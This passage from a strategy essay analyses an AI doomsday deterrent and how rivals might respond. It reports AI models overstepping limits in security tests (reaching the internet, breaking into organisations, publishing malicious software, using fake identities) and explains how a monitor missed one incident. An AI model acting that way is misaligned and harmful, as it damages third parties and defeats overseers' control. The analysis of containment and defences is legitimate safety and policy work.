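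A trigger that acted on warning data alone could have fired in 1979, in June 1980 and in 1983. One that required nuclear explosions on home soil, as Perimeter did, would not have fired in any of these cases. The president could add a similar safeguard by requiring proof that the capital had fallen before releasing the AI, but the rival might have destroyed the computing centre by then.

Successful deterrence also makes false alarms a larger share of all alarms. Suppose the holder's border sensors never miss an invasion but give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. With a 5% yearly chance of attack, about 88% of alarms would be false. If the threat cut that chance to 1%, about 97% would be false.

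An automatic trigger connected to those sensors would have about a 30% chance of releasing the AI in any year. If an officer had to approve each release and caught nine out of ten false alarms, the chance would fall to about 3.6%. That would still use up the holder's entire allowance in the base case, leaving none for the risk of a release caused by thieves, disloyal engineers or the AI itself.

People caught every false alarm described here, which is a good argument for release by order. But people doubted the 1979 alarm partly because relations were calm. The president would make the threat with an army at the border, when a report of invasion would seem far more plausible.

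### AI systems that reached outside their tests

The best evidence on the sixth route comes from AI companies' security tests in 2026. Nuclear false alarms provide no evidence about it because a missile, unlike an AI, cannot try to escape.

OpenAI's account of its July incident shows how a developer can miss an escape in progress. In late May, one of its teams noticed unapproved internet access and messages between AI agents, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of these signs. Staff blocked a known weakness and rebuilt the affected service, but the problem recurred, as it had with the worn-out circuit in 1980. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet, and they went on to break into Hugging Face.

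Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact connected, because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the tests. In six of 141,006 runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Neither Anthropic nor the firm knew that the connection was open, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

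The first search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic later found among test records it had overlooked. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

Anthropic initially thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, but it changed its mind about Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One type of automated monitor, applied afterwards, would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. If a holder used one AI to guard another, the guard could be misled in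 the same way.

British government testers had a similar experience with Mythos 5 in July. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities to submit malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

None of these incidents was a release in the president's sense, because developers could still switch the models off. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, worked together or tried to hide evidence. The incidents show that confinement can fail and that the people running it can be slow to notice, but an accidental catastrophe would also require a model that they could not switch off.

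### Why a test rate is not a yearly accident rate

Anthropic now tests for this behaviour before releasing a model. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in sandboxes, the isolated environments in which AI agents work. They deliberately weakened the sandboxes and placed something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple precautions cut how often models reached outside by up to 96%.

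Newer models also do better on a narrower measure, the use of credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 did this in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

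| What was counted | Conditions | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful action by Mythos 5 | Simulated copy of its own incident | About 80% | Anthropic |
| The same by Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | The same simulation | About 30% | Anthropic |
| Reaching outside by recent Claude models | Weakened sandbox with something useful outside | A fifth to a third | O’Rahilly and Kaviani |
| Use of outside credentials or files by Mythos 5.2 | Weakened sandbox | 3.1% | Pogorelec |
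| Break-ins at real organisations | Past security tests, some with an unnoticed internet connection | 0.004% | Anthropic |

The rates differ by a factor of about 20,000, largely because they count different things under different conditions. A test designed to elicit forbidden behavior shows what a model might do if the people running it make a particular mistake, but not how often they make that mistake. Escaping would also take much more than reaching a forbidden file, because the model would have to copy itself abroad and survive attempts to delete it. The 3.1% rate for Mythos 5.2 is therefore not an estimate of its annual chance of escape.

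Figures from ordinary use are lower. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that certain unwanted actions, all aimed at finishing the user's task, appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At a rate just under 0.01%, an AI that gave 10,000 responses a day would take such an action nearly once a day.

To calculate a yearly rate, the holder would have to know how many opportunities to escape the AI gets. Suppose it handles 1,000 tasks a day. To keep the yearly chance of release below 3.6%, the chance on each task must be below about one in ten million. To be 95% confident of this, engineers would need to run about 30 million realistic test tasks without a single release, which a large AI company could do. But escapes tend to come in clusters, because one open connection makes release possible on every task until somebody finds it. Tests run while all connections were closed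 would therefore provide little evidence about the risk once one is open.

The holder's AI might also be less reliable at staying within its limits than the models in these tests. Anthropic is trying to make its models stay within theirs, whereas the president wants an AI that stays contained for years but can't be stopped once it is released. Training it to resist correction would make it harder to stop after release, but also harder to contain until then.

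### Countries that share only the risk

At the break-even accident rate of 0.72%, the holder is no better or worse off for making the threat, but other countries are worse off. A neutral country that would suffer from any catastrophic release now faces a yearly risk of 0.82%, made up of 0.72% from accidents and 0.1% from attacks that lead to catastrophe. Over ten years this comes to about 8%, and the country's only benefit is whatever it gains from peace between the holder and the rival.

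A government that considers only its own losses ignores this harm and will accept too much risk. The risk would grow if other governments copied the holder. If ten governments each kept an AI with a 0.72% yearly chance of accidental catastrophe, the world would face about a 7% risk every year, as much as one holder creates in a decade.

### Whether accidents help the threat

A supporter of brinkmanship could reply that the risk of accidents makes the threat work. On this view, a president whose AI was perfectly confined could only threaten to order its release, and that threat would be implausible.

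A risk deters the rival from attacking only if holding back reduces it. If there is a 0.72% yearly chance of catastrophe whether or not the rival attacks, the threat is slightly weaker and the critical risk rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

An accident might still help the holder by showing that its AI is dangerous. A rival that had dismissed the AI as harmless might reconsider after it briefly escaped and shut down a port. But the rival would also learn that the holder cannot contain the AI.

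The reply works best when the president loosens the AI's confinement during a crisis and offers to tighten it again once the rival's army withdraws. Suppose this creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each week. The rival's expected loss is then about 10 a week, as much as it hopes to gain from the conquest, so it has a strong reason to leave. The holder's expected loss is also 10 a week, the same as for a year of peace without the threat. If there is otherwise an even chance of invasion, with an expected loss of 100, a few weeks of this could be worth the risk.

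The president would need engineers who could set the risk at about 1%, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that engineers could not do this. Anthropic and its partner thought the risk of a model reaching the internet was close to zero when the connection was in fact open. The president also could not be sure of ending the danger afterwards. OpenAI's staff closed the agents' way out in early July, but the agents were back on the internet within days.

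## Policy studies: how rivals should respond

The closest research on how the rival should respond covers how states might stop a competitor from building superintelligence, how they might fight an AI that has already escaped, and how a strong state might convince weaker ones that it will leave them alone. This research is relevant to most of the rival's options, which are to give way, reassure whoever holds the AI, ignore the threat, disable the AI, build defences, threaten something in return, or negotiate the AI's removal.

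### What the rival has to find out

Before choosing how to respond, the rival needs to know whether the AI exists, what would trigger its release, how much harm it could do and which acts the threat covers.

A rival will find it hard to confirm that the AI exists. Weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, according to an article from the Modern War Institute, but a finished AI leaves no such trace. The rival would have to rely on informers and intercepted messages, which Schwartz and Horowitz suggest as ways to check claims about automated nuclear weapons.

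Rivals can more easily ask what the threat covers. The president's broadcast mentioned troops crossing the border, but not an air raid on the computing centre, a blockade or an attempt to hack the trigger. North Korea was more explicit about its nuclear weapons in 2022, when, according to the Modern War Institute article, it announced that an attack endangering its nuclear command system would bring an automatic and immediate nuclear strike. A prudent rival would assume that the president's threat also covers attacks on the computing centre, and would ask privately whether it does.

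The president may prefer to stay vague about the threshold so that the rival can't act just short of it. In an essay for AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defend such vagueness. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, but they have never said exactly how destructive, and nobody seems willing to test the limit. With an automatic trigger, though, the sensors would have an exact threshold however vague the president was, so the rival could set them off by doing something it thought was allowed.

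### Giving way

If the threat applies only to invasion, the rival can comply by not invading. It gives up a conquest to which it had no right and avoids an attack that would leave it 90 worse off on average in the base example.

But other governments are watching. Suppose the president's success leads one of them to set up its own AI, with a 0.72% yearly chance of accidental catastrophe, the level at which the holder breaks even. Over ten years, this adds about a 7% chance of catastrophe, an expected loss to the rival of about 69. With two imitators, the expected loss would be about 133, which is more than the rival expects to lose by invading now.

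This is a poor argument for invading, because defying the president's threat might not deter every imitator. A government that watched the threat fail might decide that it needed a more convincing machine. But if the rival gives way, it should reward the threat as little as possible to discourage imitators. It could send its troops home, say that their exercise had finished and never mention the AI. It could also refuse to add aid, trade or diplomatic recognition. The president would then have gained only freedom from invasion, although that might be enough for a government that fears invasion.

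A quiet withdrawal might also be politically easier at home. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that if China threatened to sabotage American AI projects, negotiating could look like giving in to blackmail, and that this might prevent a settlement even if the United States ought to accept one.

### When the threat protects a conquest

The rival should be much less willing to give way if the president uses the AI as Kahn feared, to shield aggression. Suppose the president has seized one of the rival's provinces and threatens to release the AI if the rival fights to retake it. By giving way, the rival would give up the province and show other governments that such a threat can win land as well as protect it.

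The threat is also less believable, because the holder can lose the province and survive. Say the rival values the province at 30 and thinks there is a 10% chance that the president would release the AI over it. With h still at 20%, the risk of catastrophe is 2%. The critical risk is 30/1,020, or about 2.9%, so it is worthwhile for the rival to fight for the province. Neutral countries might disagree, because they would share the 2% risk and gain nothing.

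The rival can reduce this risk by promising to stop at the old border and keeping its aircraft well away from the computing centre. If it also attacked the capital, it would turn a dispute over a province into the kind of war in which the threat to release the AI is most believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz give NATO similar advice about automated nuclear threats. Because the best response depends on how credible the threat is and how much the territory matters, they recommend using war games to develop a playbook in advance. The rival might learn from such games which of its standard war plans would hit the computing centre or cut the capital's communications on the first day.

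### Reassuring the holder

A government that feels safe has less use for a doomsday threat. In the base example, the threat cuts the yearly chance of attack from 5% to 1% and saves the holder 7.2 a year, before counting accidents. If the rival's own assurances had already cut the chance to 1%, and the threat cut the remaining risk by the same proportion, to 0.2%, it would save the holder only about 1.4 a year. The holder would then do better without the threat if the yearly chance of an accidental catastrophe were above about 0.14%.

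Making the assurances believable is difficult. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies the related problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival, which the paper calls "trampling" them. If it can't convince them, they might start a war to stop it from getting that far ahead.

They see two main obstacles. A state may not keep a promise it makes today once it has become far more powerful. Its government's intentions can also change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

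Because of these obstacles, some familiar ways of showing good faith don't work. An expensive gesture proves little, because an aggressive state would pay for it too, having even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is ready. A public promise puts the state's reputation at risk, but a state that dominated the world might not care.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that a state pays at the start and recovers by keeping its word. For example, a state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it attacked. But the deposit would have to be worth more than what the state would gain by breaking its promise, and they doubt that any deposit could match the value of dominating the world.

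A border war is an easier case because the prize is smaller. A deposit of more than $200 billion would remove the profit from the $200 billion conquest imagined earlier. A great power seems unlikely to hand over such a sum, and Patell and Guest admit that escrow is well outside normal policy. The rival could more easily move its army several hundred kilometres back from the border. The army could still return, but the holder would have days of warning instead of hours, and less need for a fast trigger that might react to a false alarm.

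They also suggest building limits into the chips that run AI models and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want an AI to behave. However, the chip technology may take several more years to develop, and training doesn't always make a model follow its specification. Diplomatic assurances are not credible on their own, but regular meetings let each side notice if the other's intentions are changing.

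Partial reassurance can be enough. An adversary that is unsure whether it faces a mortal threat needs only enough confidence to refrain from war. Similarly, the president can leave the AI switched off without trusting the rival, if an invasion seems unlikely enough.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If reassurance fails, the rival may consider disabling the AI. The best-known proposal for disabling a foreign AI project is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues modelled the name on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

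They expect that no great power would let another build superintelligence unopposed, because its owner might be able to dominate everyone else. The others would threaten to sabotage the project, and fear of sabotage would discourage all of them from racing. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the likely methods as cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on the computers and energy supplies that AI training needs.

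The AI Frontiers essay explains how states could make this arrangement less dangerous. They would begin with mild sabotage and escalate only if the project continued. They would tell each other which activities they found intolerable, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement. They would allow inspections and avoid fortifying their data centres so heavily that others saw it as a step towards war.

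The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* recalls a similar, earlier proposal. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, with countries willing to bomb a data centre that violated the halt. Such schemes assume that outsiders can see dangerous progress coming and that stopping one project prevents the danger.

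Wildeford and Delaney doubt that outsiders could see a government developing such an AI. A missile launch is unmistakable and comes from a known country, whereas AI improves gradually and a government might hide its work underground or spread it over many sites. Sabotage might also fail, since the owner can rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Sabotage could even provoke a war, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

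The AI Frontiers essay answers other critics, who object that the threat may be too weak or too slow. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well continue. David Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone had time to react.

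Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections estimate a recursion would take months to years. They add that a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. They think the comparison with nuclear deterrence is mistaken because MAIM prevents a project from succeeding instead of punishing it afterwards, so it doesn't matter whether the victim can identify the saboteur.

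This is a good answer about attribution but a less convincing one about visibility, because nobody can sabotage a project they haven't found. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM.

### How sabotage could cause the release

MAIM makes most sense while an AI is still in training, because wrecking the computers then prevents the dangerous system from ever existing. Here, the holder's AI already exists, and the president has promised to release it if attacked. The holder can therefore retaliate by releasing it, a risk that MAIM's defenders could ignore in the scenario they considered.

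Sabotage meant to prevent a loss of control could then cause one. Hackers might set off an automatic trigger, or the president might mistake their intrusion for the start of the invasion. A bomb might destroy the main copy of the AI but leave another in a different city, with engineers who had orders to release it.

Tampering with the AI itself could be worse. The Modern War Institute article warns that false data and corrupted signals might destroy the guardrails of a very advanced AI and accidentally unleash it. It also describes a possible vicious circle in which a system under attack becomes more autonomous and more defensive. It suggests that nuclear powers might agree, openly or tacitly, to rule out some kinds of tampering. The warning is speculative and concerns AI linked to nuclear weapons, but it applies at least as well to an AI that a government keeps confined as a doomsday threat.

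The holder's AI may also be a smaller target than MAIM was designed for. The AI Frontiers essay argues that leading AI projects are vulnerable because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. A government that has stolen or downloaded a finished model can run it on much less hardware. The rival's best chance to interfere therefore comes years before the president's broadcast, when the holder is still buying chips or training a model, but the rival may not yet know that there is anything to stop.

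### The case for striking first

Leaving the AI alone is also dangerous. If the rival counts the 7% chance of an accidental catastrophe over ten years, its critical risk rises from 1% to about 8%.

The president's 10% threat is still just enough to deter a simple invasion, but the rival now has much more reason to bomb the computing centre first. To be worthwhile, the raid would have to succeed only a little more than one time in five, instead of more than nine times in ten.

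Even a rival with no interest in conquest might consider a raid. If the raid failed, there would be a 10% chance that the president caused a catastrophe in response, and a 50% chance that the president did nothing and kept the AI, leaving the 7% danger in place. The total risk after a failed raid would be 13.5% (10% plus half of 7%). Not raiding carries a 7% risk, so a raid would reduce the danger if it had at least about a 50% chance of success.

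| Situation | Risk of catastrophe if the rival invades | Critical risk | Better for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base figures | 10% | 1% | Stay at home |
| 7% risk from leaving the AI in place | 10% | 8% | Stay at home |
| The same, with a raid that works one time in four | 7.5% | 8% | Invade, narrowly |
| Base figures, with defences that cut h to 1% | 0.5% | 1% | Invade |
| 7% risk from leaving the AI in place, with the same defences | 0.5% | 1.3% | Invade |

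These calculations make a raid look better than it is. They assume that the rival knows where every copy is, and that a raid that destroys the computing centre never causes a release. They also treat the ten-year danger as if the rival had to accept all of it today, when it could wait a year, improve its defences, negotiate and reconsider. Waiting a year carries about a 0.7% chance of catastrophe, so a raid is hard to justify unless the danger is growing quickly or the rival is about to lose the ability to carry one out.

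*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that it is unclear how much an attack on AI infrastructure would escalate a conflict, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be legal targets. The researchers want governments to settle such questions in advance.

### Defences

Defences reduce h, the chance that a release would be catastrophic. If the rival cut h from 20% to 1%, the risk from invading would fall from 10% to 0.5%. That is below the critical risk of 1%, so the threat would no longer deter the rival.

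Cutting h that far means stopping 19 of every 20 releases that would otherwise be catastrophic. No single defence is likely to do this, but several together might. If three independent defences each stopped two-thirds of such releases, h would fall to about 0.7%. That result depends heavily on the defences being independent, and an AI clever enough to get past one might get past all three for the same reason.

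The Los Alamos researchers recommend three kinds of preparation against a rogue AI. Scientists should study such systems in realistic conditions on a computer isolated from all networks. Governments should train response teams and put equipment in place before they need it. They should also keep more of their plans secret, because today's models are trained on published material, including the methods people would use to catch them.

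Defences would protect people from accidents as well as from the president, so the 7% ten-year danger would fall to 0.35%, and a peaceful rival would have little reason left to bomb anything. But they would also make it safe for an aggressive rival to invade. The president can't tell which kind of rival is building them, so might install an automatic trigger if a neighbour began rapidly disconnecting its power stations from the internet. That would raise p to 100% and bring the risk from invading back up to 1%, which is the critical risk. The rival could make its defences less alarming by moving its army back at the same time, and by helping neutral countries and the holder to build the same ones.

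### Emergency measures after a release

If the AI escaped and the ordinary defences failed, governments might turn to the three drastic measures that Vermeer studied. The United States might be able to take them alone and at short notice, but each would require conditions that are hard to meet.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the pulse by 90%, and large data centres may be shielded about as well. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people would need it to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start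 of a nuclear attack and retaliate.

Another is to shut down the internet worldwide. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop telling other networks how to reach them. The American government would need control of nearly all of these companies at once, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Addresses.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
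- **Cables and exchanges.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the rest could find other routes.

Shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this offline. In the meantime, they would lose much of what depends on the internet, including banking, traffic control and public safety services.

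The remaining measure is to send other software after the rogue AI. "Digital vermin", as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them. It would have to break into computers, beat an opponent that adapts and stay under human control. Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may conflict, because tight control could make the hunter/killer AI lose to an unrestricted opponent. However, it would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but they are highly speculative and could themselves get out of control.

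Vermeer suggests that governments use the hunters first, then restrict the internet to stop the AI from spreading again, and keep the nuclear explosions as a last resort. Since even this might fail, Vermeer concludes that governments should focus on prevention and on planning together before a crisis.

The rival would be better placed than the government in Vermeer's study, because the president has announced the threat in advance and the AI would start from one country. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, because they could not reach an AI that was already everywhere. Such measures might be the most useful ones in the first hours after a release. The holder's neighbours could prepare to disconnect its cables within minutes. Cutting the cables would not stop satellite links or copies stored abroad, and the neighbours would have to wait until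 the AI was out, because cutting a country's communications during a crisis looks much like the start of an invasion.

### Threats in return and sanctions

The rival could threaten to punish the holder for releasing the AI. Threatening massive retaliation would add little, because the president would release the AI only when the country was already losing a war. It might work better to threaten the engineers with trial if they obey the order and promise them protection if they refuse. If this cut p from 50% to 4%, the risk from invading would fall to 0.8%, again below the critical risk. This approach would have no effect on an automatic trigger.

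Sanctions would punish the holder for keeping the AI ready for release. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that governments publicly promise to penalize any country they find building an automated nuclear launch system, for example with economic sanctions. The same promise could cover systems for releasing an AI.

For sanctions to work, governments would have to announce them in peacetime, before anyone had built the system. In the base example, the threat reduces the holder's losses by 7.2 a year, but a 0.5% yearly chance of an accidental catastrophe adds an expected loss of 5. Sanctions that took away more than the remaining 2.2 a year would leave the holder worse off with the threat than without it. When an invasion is looming, the threat reduces the holder's losses by 72, and the same sanctions would hardly matter.

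Schwartz and Horowitz also advise nuclear-armed states to strengthen the forces they would use to retaliate after a first strike, so that they feel less need for automation. A state without nuclear weapons could get some of the same security from anti-tank missiles, a dispersed government and allies. Neutral countries that fear a release would have a selfish reason to help pay for such measures, on condition that the state gave up the AI.

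### Agreements and crisis channels

Schwartz and Horowitz propose an international treaty against automating nuclear launches. A binding agreement among more nuclear powers would be stronger than the informal understanding between the United States and China, particularly if each country also wrote the ban into its own law. They concede that checking compliance might be impossible, but a country caught breaking a formal promise would still face greater consequences than one caught breaking an informal understanding.

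A treaty against AI doomsday threats would be easier to enforce in one way than a ban on automated launch systems. A government can hide a launch system, but it must reveal a threat to deter anyone with it, so violators would expose themselves. However, a president willing to risk a global catastrophe to stop an invasion would probably be willing to break a treaty too.

Negotiating the removal of an AI that already exists would be harder. Patell and Guest explain that a state trying to prove its AI poses no threat has to show both that its known systems are safe and that it has no others. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole country.

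This suggests that a deal with the holder should cover computers instead of files. Nobody can prove that the last copy of a model is gone, but inspectors can count advanced chips and watch them leave the country. The rival could pull back its army in stages as the chips were shipped out, so neither side would have to make all its concessions first. The deal would work best against a large model that needs a data centre and would do little about a small one that can run on household devices.

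The two sides would need a way to talk about accidents. A president whose AI had escaped would be tempted to say nothing for fear of an air raid, even though the first hours would be the best time to stop the AI. The rival could promise in advance not to treat a prompt warning as an attack, and to send engineers to help rather than bomb the country. Neutral countries would need the same warning, so a private line between the two capitals, such as Washington and Beijing, would not be enough.
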